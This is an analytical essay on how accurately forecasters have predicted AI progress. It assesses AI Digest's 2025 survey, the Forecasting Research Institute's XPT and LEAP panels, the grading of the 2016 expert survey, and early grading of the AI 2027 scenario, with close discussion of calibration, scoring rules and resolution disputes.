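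The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. The median was more accurate than a prediction of no change would have been on every question in the table except public concern, where the median missed by almost 1.4 percentage points and a prediction of no change would have missed by about 0.2. But the published results do not compare the medians with forecasts that extended past trends.

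Cybench had the largest forecast error of any benchmark, at 20 points. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that entrants had written and concluded that some entrants had not extrapolated the existing trend, while others had expected laboratories to withhold high hacking scores. Entrants also started from an outdated value, because AI Digest had told them that the best score so far was 35%. It did not know that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for o1, OpenAI's model before o3.

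The starting value for revenue was also out of date, because it used OpenAI's figure from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Many entrants wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, which is closer than the median forecast but still far too low, since revenue grew about 4.8-fold. Entrants may also have forecast total revenue for 2025 instead of the annualized figure, but only two of the 33 written explanations clearly show this. Most of the error seems to have come from underestimating growth.

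### Accurate medians and calibrated forecasters

The combined median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, within a point of the outcome, but that accuracy depended on how many entrants happened to answer before and after OpenAI announced o3. The median was about 30 points too low among forecasts made before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those made after it. If the survey had closed a day before the announcement, the median would have been a large underestimate, which o3 had already exceeded by the end of 2024.

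An accurate median does not show that forecasters are calibrated, whatever the reason for its accuracy, because it leaves out their uncertainty. AI Digest let entrants add 80% intervals, ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. Across the seven questions in the table, 702 of 906 intervals (77.5%) contained the outcome.

The overall figure is limited evidence of good calibration because the 906 intervals concern only seven outcomes. All the revenue intervals were scored against the same result, which was high enough that 42% of them missed it. One or two different outcomes would have changed the overall figure. It also averages cautious people with overconfident ones, so it could be close to 80% even if few individuals were calibrated. Fewer than two-fifths of the people who answered each question gave intervals, and they may have thought harder about uncertainty than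 the rest.

Each individual gave at most seven intervals, too few to tell whether they were calibrated. If the questions are independent, someone whose 80% intervals contain the outcome only half the time would still be right on at least five of seven about 23% of the time. A perfectly calibrated person would be right on all seven only about 21% of the time.

Sometimes analysts can detect overconfidence before any outcomes are known. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked his readers for 90% intervals, as wide as they liked, on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) describes one question about the share of human entrants that an AI system would beat in a programming contest. Whatever the answer turned out to be, at least half of the readers' intervals would miss it. This would prove little alone, because calibrated forecasters can occasionally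 all miss the same question, but Carlini found overconfidence on every question.

### Ranking the entrants

Neither Epoch AI's nor the AI Futures Project's account of the results gives the formula used to rank entrants. Scores ran from about −6 to 2, and the group averages were close to zero, so the formula probably compares each entrant with the others, much as a peer score does. The long tail below zero suggests that a bad forecast could lower a score far more than a good one could raise it.

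Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, came third, and Peter Wildeford, a regular top finisher in forecasting contests, came 14th. Their results are weak evidence that the ranking reflects skill, because Epoch AI mentions them as examples of well-known entrants and does not report how all the entrants with strong records did. Even an entrant who answered every question had only ten with outcomes, five of them on benchmarks whose scores tend to rise together.

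The ranking also doesn't show which camp in the debate about AI timelines is right. On the benchmark questions, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored −0.014 on average and those who expected them later scored +0.059, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). The AI Futures Project noted that entrants had been about right on benchmarks and had a median date of 2030 for human-level machines, which "naively" suggests that AI is on track for 2030. But entrants with later dates forecast the benchmarks at least as well, so accuracy on benchmarks gives little reason to prefer the earlier date. As Epoch AI points out, someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to human-level machines can expect scores to rise quickly and still expect those machines to take decades.

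Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project chose the scoring method and was responsible for deciding the outcomes. He stayed anonymous on the leaderboard for that reason, but three of his colleagues competed under their own names, and all finished in the top 10%. Nothing suggests that he favoured them. Still, a contest that wants outsiders to trust its ranking would do better to follow CASP, where the assessors are independent of the entrants.

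### When the questions changed

Four of the survey's questions used OpenAI's own risk levels, so the company controlled both the outcomes and the scale. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework that defined the levels. By then its o3-mini model had reached medium risk for autonomy and its Deep Research system had reached medium risk for cybersecurity, so those two questions resolved Yes. Their median forecasts were 65% and 60%. If OpenAI had replaced the framework a few months earlier, these questions might have had no clear answer either.

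The new framework left out persuasion, so that question went unscored. In May 2025, AI Digest expected to mark the question on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats ambiguous because the new framework tracked this risk differently, but the question resolved Yes in the final results. Under the old definition, a model posed a high risk if it gave people with only basic training meaningful help in creating such a threat, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 met this condition.

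The organisers could defensibly count this question or exclude it, but the two choices lead to very different scores. The median forecast on it was 30%. If it counts, the median forecasts on OpenAI's risk levels have an average Brier score of 0.26 over three questions, slightly worse than always forecasting 50%. If it is excluded, the average over the other two is 0.14, which is fairly good.

Epoch AI first reported an OSWorld outcome of 66.3% and corrected it to 72.6% after publication. The correction doubled the median's error from 6.3 points to 12.6 and moved the result just past 72.4%, the score of the computer science students who provided the human comparison. On a yes-or-no question about whether AI would match the students by the end of 2025, the correction would have changed the answer from No to Yes. The appendix with the interval data still uses 66.3%, so the 85.8% in the table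 may refer to the old outcome.

An update in July 2025 also changed most of OSWorld's tasks, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live data from the web. By the end of the year, the test was therefore substantially different from the one whose score entrants had forecast, and the students' score came from the old version.

On two other benchmarks, the starting value is open to dispute. OpenAI reported the 24% for o3 on FrontierMath, while the outcome came from Epoch AI, whose tests often produce lower scores. Epoch AI's own best result for o3 was 18.7%, so by its measurements alone the best score rose by 22 points in 2025 rather than 17. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI lists 71.7% for o3, but AI Digest rejected that figure because it came from the best of five attempts. Without it, the best score at the end of 2024 was about 62%, and a forecast of no change would have been off by about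 19 points instead of 9. The median forecast's error of 7.1 points looks considerably better by that comparison.

### Whether the errors changed direction

| Contest | Questions with outcomes | Time to outcome | Forecasts of benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's tournament | 69 | Mostly up to about two years | Too low overall |
| Steinhardt's contest, first year | 4 | About ten months | Far too low on MATH and MMLU |
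| AI Digest's survey for 2025 | 10 | 11 to 13 months | Slightly or clearly too low on four of five, too high on one |

Entrants still mostly underestimated benchmark results, but their errors got smaller. Four of the five medians in AI Digest's survey were below the outcome, although the errors on RE-Bench and FrontierMath were trivial. Entrants overestimated the fifth result, on SWE-bench Verified, and the AI Futures Project found that the scenario *AI 2027* had overestimated it too.

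The choice of questions explains part of this. MATH scores were in single digits in 2021, so forecasters could underestimate progress by a wide margin. On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was 88%, so the outcome could exceed it by at most 12 points. It could fall short by up to 16 points if nobody improved on o3. Large underestimates are possible only on benchmarks with much room left to improve, so contests that include benchmarks close to saturation will tend to show smaller ones.

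Who enters probably matters too. AI Digest's respondents expected faster progress than most people, and those who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than the rest. A more typical group would probably have given lower forecasts and so underestimated progress on four of the benchmarks by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent panel of experts did underestimate progress on a competitive programming benchmark, although that was a different test.

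Metaculus hosted a parallel version of the survey, which could have allowed a direct comparison of crowds on the same questions, but it attracted very few people. In early November 2025, several of its questions had three or four forecasters each, who expected 62.3% on Cybench, 52.3% on OSWorld and $19.7 billion in revenue. All three figures were too low, but there were too few forecasts to tell much about how a different crowd would have done.

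The announcement of o3 may be the most important factor. Before it, even these unusually bullish entrants underestimated FrontierMath by about 30 points, close to the error that Hypermind's forecasters had made on MATH. Both benchmarks were new and had very low scores until a model suddenly did much better. Entrants who answered after the announcement knew that this jump had already happened. They may also have differed from the earlier entrants in other ways, so the comparison is not controlled. But it suggests that forecasters in late 2024 were no better at anticipating a jump than forecasters in 2021, and that many of them happened to answer just after one.

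On economic questions, forecasters slightly overestimated the indicators in Open Philanthropy's tournament but underestimated revenue by almost half in AI Digest's survey. The tournament asked about different quantities, though, such as the market value of technology companies and the weight of information technology in the S&P 500 share index, neither of which depends only on AI. Forecasters overestimated public attention in both contests, as measured by the number of AI papers in the earlier tournament and public concern about technology in the later survey. The 2025 revenue result does not fit a pattern Prieto had tentatively described, in which AI does surprisingly well on benchmarks while its effects on the world lag behind.

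### The 2026 survey

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project are running the survey again for 2026, with questions on benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and "uplift" (the help AI gives people with their work). Entries closed on 25 January 2026. A second round allows comparison of forecasts by a similar group in successive years, although some questions are new.

One concerns the doubling time of METR's time horizon. Manifold, where people trade with play money, has a market on the same question, and Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* describes how it will resolve. Whenever a model sets a new record, the organisers take all the record-setting models from the preceding 12 months and fit a straight line to the logarithm of their time horizons. The doubling time is then:

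Doubling time = ln 2 / slope of the line

If the record rose steadily from 4 hours 49 minutes to 19 hours over a year, it would double almost twice, giving a doubling time of about six months. The result also depends on when the models in between appeared, so two years with the same starting and ending values can have different doubling times. Fitting a line makes the result less sensitive to one noisy measurement than asking for the highest horizon would.

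The method creates a problem if METR stops publishing measurements. One trader calculated that if METR published none for models after Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in early 2026, the question would resolve to a doubling time of 3.7 months, based on seven models from the year before that release. The result would then mostly measure progress in 2025, even though the question is about 2026. Another trader worried mainly that METR might not be able to measure such long horizons. In early March 2026, the market gave a 53% chance to a doubling time under four months.

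The other new question asks for the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. The median on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* was about 172 in late March and about 174 by 19 April. An index depends less on any one test than the five separate benchmarks did, but Epoch AI can revise the calculation. The rules therefore allow the organisers to adjust the scores if their meaning changes, or to mark the question ambiguous.

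The rules for both questions reflect the difficulties of 2025. They allow for a successor to METR's set of tasks, exclude scores obtained by picking the best of several attempts, and require that a system cost no more than paying a human to do the same work. They also leave much to judgement. For the doubling time, Lifland can adjust scores if a model's training data contained the test tasks, and can decide whether to include models that METR evaluates after the end of the year. He has the final say, as he did on the 2025 survey.

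Underestimates may be larger again in 2026. Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, published her forecasts for the year on 14 January. The following month, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she called her software engineering forecasts already "much too conservative".

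## Recruited panels of experts and superforecasters

The respondents to AI Digest's survey chose to enter it and were unusually bullish about AI. An organiser who recruits forecasters can decide what kinds of people take part and compare specialists with people who have good forecasting records on other subjects. FRI has done this in two large projects, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in 2025. It has published a formal accuracy report on the XPT but apparently not on LEAP, though a few LEAP forecasts can already be compared with results.

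### How the XPT worked

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had 169 people forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. About half were superforecasters and the rest were experts in those subjects. FRI's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while a post on X by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The difference is too small to matter much for the results.

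The recruitment call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, advertised questions with horizons of less than three years, ten years, and 30 years or more. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the results to estimate the value of scientific research, describes the procedure. Participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up of only superforecasters or only experts. Later the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated again and submitted new forecasts. Participants could win prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, payable after those dates, and had incentives to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

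Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about long-run threats from AI, and that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. FRI ran the tournament partly to find out whether accuracy on shorter-term questions could show which side to trust when argument can't settle such a disagreement.

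### Four AI outcomes

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had outcomes. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* highlights four outcomes on AI progress, and both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated progress on all four. Three were scores on MATH, MMLU and the reading test QuALITY. AI systems achieved the fourth, a gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad for school pupils, in July 2025.

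| AI outcome | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The first three rows presumably give the probability of a score at least as high as the actual one, since the chance of any exact benchmark score is tiny. For example, if a forecaster thought a score had a 25% chance of reaching 70 and the actual score was 70, her figure would be 25%. On the Olympiad question, participants forecast a year, so the equivalent figure is the probability of a gold by the year it happened.

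On this reading, a forecaster whose median was exactly right gets 50%, so the experts were close on QuALITY. A higher figure is not always better, because someone certain that every benchmark would reach 100% would have got 100% on all three, whatever the actual scores were. The figures therefore show which way forecasters erred, but they are not proper scores. A calibrated forecaster's figures would average about 50% over many questions.

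The figures are also averages across people. An average of 10% could mean that everyone thought the outcome unlikely, or that most people ruled it out while a few expected it.

The XPT participants' underestimate of progress on MATH is more striking because they could revise their forecasts until 31 October 2022, four months after the best score had jumped to about 50% and surprised the forecasters in Steinhardt's contest. Steinhardt included XPT participants when he graded forecasts for June 2023 in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023).

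### Why these outcomes cannot rank the two groups

The experts gave all four outcomes a higher probability than the superforecasters did, and all four results were higher than either group expected. The experts may have understood AI better, but the evidence for this is thin, mainly because the four outcomes, like the benchmark scores in AI Digest's survey, are not independent.

A rough calculation that treats each group as a single forecaster shows how much this matters. If the four questions were independent, Fisher's method can combine the results by multiplying the four probabilities and working out how often a calibrated forecaster would get a product that small. That would happen about 0.8% of the time for the superforecasters' product and 13% for the experts'. On that assumption, the superforecasters were almost certainly too pessimistic about AI, and the experts may just have been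 unlucky. But if all four outcomes reflect one underlying event, each group has had one surprise. A calibrated forecaster would see a surprise as large as the superforecasters' about one time in ten, and one as large as the experts' about one time in four.

The experts may also have expected faster technological progress in general. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. These experts were not necessarily the same people as the experts on AI, but their larger errors are consistent with experts in any technology tending to expect a lot from it. That tendency makes forecasts more accurate when the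 technology advances quickly, as AI did, and less accurate when it doesn't.

The Olympiad question could also be scored by mid-2025 only if AI had already won a gold. Questions that can resolve early in this way nearly always make forecasters seem to have underestimated the pace of progress. Without the Olympiad question, the average probabilities are 30.0% for experts and 12.2% for superforecasters, so the gap doesn't depend on that question, but it does rest on three benchmarks.

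### Results over all 38 questions

On the full set of questions, the gap between the most and least accurate groups was only 0.18 standard deviations and not statistically significant. Experts forecasting within their own subject did about as well as superforecasters. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the difference between the 50th and 3rd percentiles.

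Individual participants nevertheless failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. FRI explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or slow-moving quantities, whose trends continued. People who think hard about how the world might change can easily do worse on such questions than people who assume it will stay the same.

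This finding probably doesn't carry over to AI, since predicting no change would have been wrong on all four AI outcomes.

The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, which would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat the trend. Taking the median cancels errors in opposite directions but can't remove an error that most people share, and most participants underestimated AI progress.

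### Whether short-run accuracy says anything about long-run views

FRI sorted the XPT participants into four groups by accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So far, the results give no reason to prefer either the optimists or the pessimists about existential risk.

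The test could easily have missed a modest relationship. With 169 people, an analyst has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is at least about 0.22. Luck in the accuracy scores also lowers the measured correlation. If half of the variation in measured accuracy were luck, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.21. FRI's description of accuracy as "limited evidence" about whose long-term estimates are credible seems right.

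There is also reason to expect little correlation even with perfect data. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that participants agreed much more about near-term AI outcomes than about AI risk. Two people can expect the same benchmark scores and disagree completely about whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, just as they can about when human-level machines will arrive. Short-run questions could distinguish between the two camps only if the camps predicted different answers, and such questions seem hard to find.

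Even a strong correlation would have been hard to interpret. People who habitually expect little change would score well on questions where most dramatic events didn't happen, and would also tend to give low estimates of extinction risk. Their accuracy would then reflect a habit that suited the period but might fail in the cases that matter.

Long-run forecasts take decades to check. In *Long range subjective probability*, Tetlock and colleagues scored experts on questions from 1988 and 1997 that became fully resolvable only in 2022. To give the forecasters a fair chance, they chose variables that change slowly: national borders and which countries have nuclear weapons. AI capabilities change about as fast as anything people forecast, so even a good record on borders would be limited evidence that experts can predict them.

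The next large set of XPT outcomes comes in 2030 and will allow FRI to repeat the comparison with forecasts made about eight years ahead. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%. If he doesn't, their Brier scores will be 0.0001 and 0.0081, a difference too small to mean anything. If he does, their scores will be 0.98 and 0.83, and readers will probably treat this as a victory for the experts even though it is a single outcome that depends on one man's opinion. Other questions for 2030 concern labour force participation in rich countries and the share of US output from software and information services.

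### How LEAP works

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe a series of surveys, planned to be roughly monthly, in which the same people answer new questions and some repeated ones. The panel has 339 experts. The researchers sought people whom policymakers might consult, such as highly cited AI researchers, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions for comparison.

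Not every panelist answers every survey. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public responded to the survey of August and September 2025. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. Over the first three waves, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, and their written explanations averaged 92 words per forecast. This makes LEAP unusual among surveys of AI experts, many of which collect quick answers without reasons.

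On yes-or-no questions, panellists give a probability. On most numerical questions, they give a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile. For instance, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030 and gave a 25th percentile of 9%, meaning they saw a 75% chance that the figure would be at least 9%.

Three quantiles are quick to supply and can be scored with a proper rule, such as those FluSight uses, but they leave out the extremes. Two panellists could give identical answers even if one thought an outcome far above the 75th percentile was almost impossible and the other thought it had a real chance. This is a serious loss on AI questions, where the most important results have often been far above the median.

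The work-hours question also shows that a starting value can be wrong. FRI told panellists that the current figure was 2%, based on an early version of a research paper. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use its midpoint, 4.1%. An expert who wrote 18% because she expected a ninefold rise would have written 37% if she had started from 4.1%. In 2030, the scorers will not be able to tell whether an error came from her judgement or from the number she was given.

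LEAP's panellists disagree widely, which should make the eventual scores informative. A quarter of experts expected AI-discovered drugs to account for more than half of sales from newly approved US drugs in 2040, and another quarter expected less than a tenth. Murphy and colleagues estimate that disagreement between experts accounts for 51% of the total variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other 49%. Economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy researchers gave similar forecasts as groups, so profession doesn't explain the disagreement.

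Repeating a question also makes it possible to check forecasts before the outcome is known. In its first wave, FRI asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale from 1 to 10 devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. FRI asked again nine months later, in the eighth wave. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

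Forecasters should revise their estimates when there is news, but if they use all the information they have, they should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. If they expect to raise an estimate later, they should raise it now. If the panel's averages kept rising wave after wave, that would suggest panellists react too little to news. One rise over nine months is not enough to show this, and most individuals barely moved: 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% rose by more than one, and 11% fell by more than one.

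### Early comparisons with outcomes

The fourth wave, in November and December 2025, included a question on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of very difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems after the survey closed. The question will therefore resolve at 33% or higher, and GPT-5.2 reached the experts' median forecast for 2030 about five years early.

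The size of that error is much less certain than a comparison of 14% with 33% suggests, because the set had only 15 problems. A reader of FRI's post pointed out that when FRI asked the question, each of the top four models had solved just one problem, for a score of about 7%. Between them they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, including two that none of those four had solved. On a test this small, one problem is worth almost seven points, and a model that solves five of 15 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%. The experts' forecasts still look too low, because even the bottom of that range is slightly above their median for 2026. The benchmark also changes its problems regularly, so a question that counts the best score on any set gives models several chances at an easy set.

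In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, FRI told panellists that the longest METR time horizon at an 80% success rate so far was 1.5 hours, and asked what the longest would be by the end of 2026. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was already above the public's median and within 24 minutes of the superforecasters'.

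The record can only rise unless METR revises it, so these medians will probably turn out too low. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year implies a doubling about every seven months. With a doubling every four months, the horizon would have reached about 6.4 hours. Panellists may have expected a slowdown or may not have worked out what the trend implied. A few who answered in the last days could have seen METR's result, which would make the medians slightly better than a forecast made in April.

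Panellists' longer-range answers imply a much sharper slowdown. The median expert gave a 50% chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave the same chance by 2028. If the horizon grew from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030, it would double only about once every two and a half to three years. Medians from two separate questions may not reflect any one person's views, and an expert could have a reason to expect progress to stall. But a panel's organisers could detect this kind of inconsistency and ask members about it before either question resolves.

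Both comparisons point in the same direction as the XPT, but they cover only two outcomes, and FRI chose to highlight them soon after a surprising result. A question on which progress had been slow would not yet have attracted attention. A fair test would score every LEAP question that resolves on a given date. The fourth wave alone included questions for 2026 on data centre capacity, the share of inexperienced people among new hires at large technology companies, and AI companies' value per employee.

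### The dispute over the progress scenarios

LEAP's first wave also included a broader question about three scenarios for AI capabilities at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person around eight hours, and some household robots can load a dishwasher with occasional help. In the rapid one, AI compresses years of research into days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer by itself. FRI asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one.

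Murphy and colleagues first reported these figures as chances. Yarrow Bouchard, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), objected that FRI had asked for shares of a vote. Someone who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may think the candidate is almost certain to win. Bouchard also gave the example of asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted since the question was asked. Almost any sensible answer is close to 0% or 100%, and neither is the probability of an eruption.

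An invented example shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. If it happens, she expects 80% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 10% to choose the rapid scenario anyway. The share she should expect is:

0.20 × 80% + 0.80 × 10% = 24%

That happens to be near her real probability of 20%. But a colleague who is sure that progress will not be rapid would give the same answer if he thought 24% of the panel would say it was. The best answer also depends on the scoring, since she should report the average, 24%, if FRI scores by squared error and the median, 10%, if it scores by absolute error. Readers can't infer what the experts believed about AI from the published 23%, and it is unclear how many of the experts noticed what FRI had asked.

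One of the report's authors, replying to Bouchard, defended the question as a form of intersubjective resolution, in which a group's later judgement serves as the outcome. (Reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers, is a related idea.) Intersubjective resolution has the advantage of letting FRI score forecasts about a vague scenario with no objective answer, and pay people for accuracy. However, the score will partly measure how well panellists know their colleagues. Panellists will also vote on the outcome of their own forecasts, although a single vote hardly matters in a panel of more than 300.

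FRI accepted the complaint about wording and, by early December 2025, had changed the report and its public summary to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The corrected sentence is accurate, but few readers wanted to know how experts expected the panel to answer. Good Judgment later made a milder complaint about the fifth wave, arguing that FRI's blog post had left out nuance in the full report.

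The two sides did not settle Bouchard's original objection, that even the slow scenario describes a lot of progress and that panellists could not choose anything slower. Bouchard thought this might lead them to overestimate progress in general. The author replied that "best match" covers worlds slower than the slow scenario, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Another reader found that hard to believe. If people disagree this much about what AI could do in 2025, the vote in 2030 will depend partly on how strictly voters read the scenarios.

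Bouchard cited an earlier FRI survey on human extinction by 2100 to show how much wording can matter. The median answer was 5% when respondents gave a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when they gave odds after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. The LEAP author replied that this is a known difficulty with very small probabilities and should not be confused with the effects of wording in general. That seems fair for the scenario question, where the answers are far from zero. It is a bigger problem for studies of long-run risk, because correlating estimates with forecasters' accuracy is unreliable when the answer format can change those estimates by a factor of 750,000.

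In the eighth wave, FRI worded a similar question more clearly. It asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and for the likely year if they do. It defined AGI as a system on sale that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% probability, and a median year of 2050 if the panel does agree. Because the 2050 figure assumes agreement, the two answers together imply about a 40% chance of agreement by that year, rather than even odds.

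## Published forecasts graded afterwards

People publish most forecasts of AI progress in surveys, essays and scenarios rather than entering them in contests. Sometimes a reader or the forecaster checks them later. This grading can cover longer horizons than most contests do, and it includes well-known forecasters whose views were never formally tested. But the grader has to choose the resolution criteria and scoring method after the outcomes are known, and these choices can change the result a lot.

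### The 2016 survey of AI researchers

In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, writing simple Python code and producing a bestselling novel. For each task, respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of it being feasible to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Levermore (2023) graded the median answers six and a half years later in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*.

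The survey called a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Nobody can observe that, so Levermore counted a task only if an AI system had publicly done it by February 2023. To allow for the year of work, he compared the results with the experts' forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey. This rule penalizes forecasts about tasks that nobody attempted. For example, the experts gave a 90% chance that AI would beat people at the video game Angry Birds within six years. Levermore marked this milestone as not reached, although the most likely reason is that no laboratory had seriously tried.

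Levermore also had to turn dates into probabilities. If the experts gave a task a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, their probability for 5.5 years was somewhere in between. He rounded down to the nearest stated figure, in this case 10%, and rounded any probability below 10% up to 10%. This left 24 tasks at 10%, seven at 50% and one (winning the World Series of Poker) at 90%.

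Using finer guesses at the probabilities, he estimated that the experts had expected about nine milestones to happen. He judged that ten had happened, but many of the verdicts were debatable, so his 90% interval ran from 7 to 15. The experts' Brier score was 0.19.

### What the disputed verdicts changed

Readers disputed several verdicts, and Levermore reversed two. He had counted the StarCraft II milestone as met, but the survey asked for a system that could beat the best human players at least half the time. DeepMind's AlphaStar had beaten 99.8% of players but did not reliably beat the champions. He had also ruled that AI could not concisely explain its play in computer games. A reader reported that ChatGPT had explained its chess moves, and Levermore changed his mind after playing Scrabble with it.

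The two reversals left the count at ten but raised the Brier score to 0.21. The whole increase came from the task of explaining game play, because StarCraft was one of the seven tasks forecast at 50%, which have a squared error of 0.25 whether or not they happen. Changing the verdict on any of the 24 tasks forecast at 10% changes the average by 0.025. One reader found a high-school essay by Microsoft's Bing chatbot that seemed to deserve high marks. Levermore agreed that it passed but left it out because the chatbot had been released too late. Counting it would have raised the score to 0.24.

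The revised score is hardly better than that of a forecast giving every task the same chance. The experts' forecasts implied that nine of the 32 milestones, or 28%, would be met, and giving every task a 28% chance would have scored about 0.22. Levermore worried that rounding down had penalised the experts unfairly, but interpolating linearly between their stated dates also gives about 0.22. The experts were about right on the overall pace, but their score is little evidence that they could tell which tasks would come first.

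Levermore tested the experts' pace by making every wait in their forecasts 1.5 times longer or shorter. In his first version, the shifted forecasts scored 0.26 and 0.27, though his summary and main text differ on which score belongs to which shift. After the reversals, later dates scored 0.26 and sooner ones 0.29. Both are worse than the experts' 0.21, which supports his conclusion that they were neither much too bullish nor much too bearish. The margin may be smaller, however, because applying his rounding rule to the published dates reproduces 0.19 and 0.21 for the real forecasts but gives only about 0.24 and 0.25 for the shifted ones.

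To test whether the experts knew which tasks would come first, he shuffled their forecasts among the tasks once and got 0.31. One shuffle is not enough, because results vary from shuffle to shuffle. The average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, and about 11% of them do at least as well as the experts. That figure would have been about 3% with the original verdicts, so reversing two of them weakened the evidence of skill from fairly good to weak, even though the number of successes stayed the same. Even 11% is probably too low, because it treats the tasks as independent, and several of the ten successes depended on large language models.

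Some of the survey's respondents instead estimated how likely each task was within 10, 20 or 50 years. Respondents asked for dates gave a median of ten years for a 50% chance of AI writing a top-forty song, while those asked for probabilities gave it a 27.5% chance within ten years. Levermore could not grade the probabilities in 2023 because the shortest horizon ended in 2026. Grading them could lead to a different verdict on much the same experts.

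### AI 2027 and the pace of progress

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI systems take over all coding and then advance to superintelligence during 2027. It contains many numerical predictions for specific dates. In February 2026, two of its authors, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, graded those for 2025. The AI Futures Project found that overall quantitative progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

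Their measure is a "pace of progress" multiplier. A value of 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario, and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. When reality has reached the predicted level, the idea can be written as:

Pace = time taken in the scenario / time taken in reality

In the scenario, the leading company's valuation rises from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached $500 billion in October. The rise took roughly three months in the scenario and six and a half in reality, so real growth was about 45% as fast, close to the 44% that Lifland and Kokotajlo gave for valuation.

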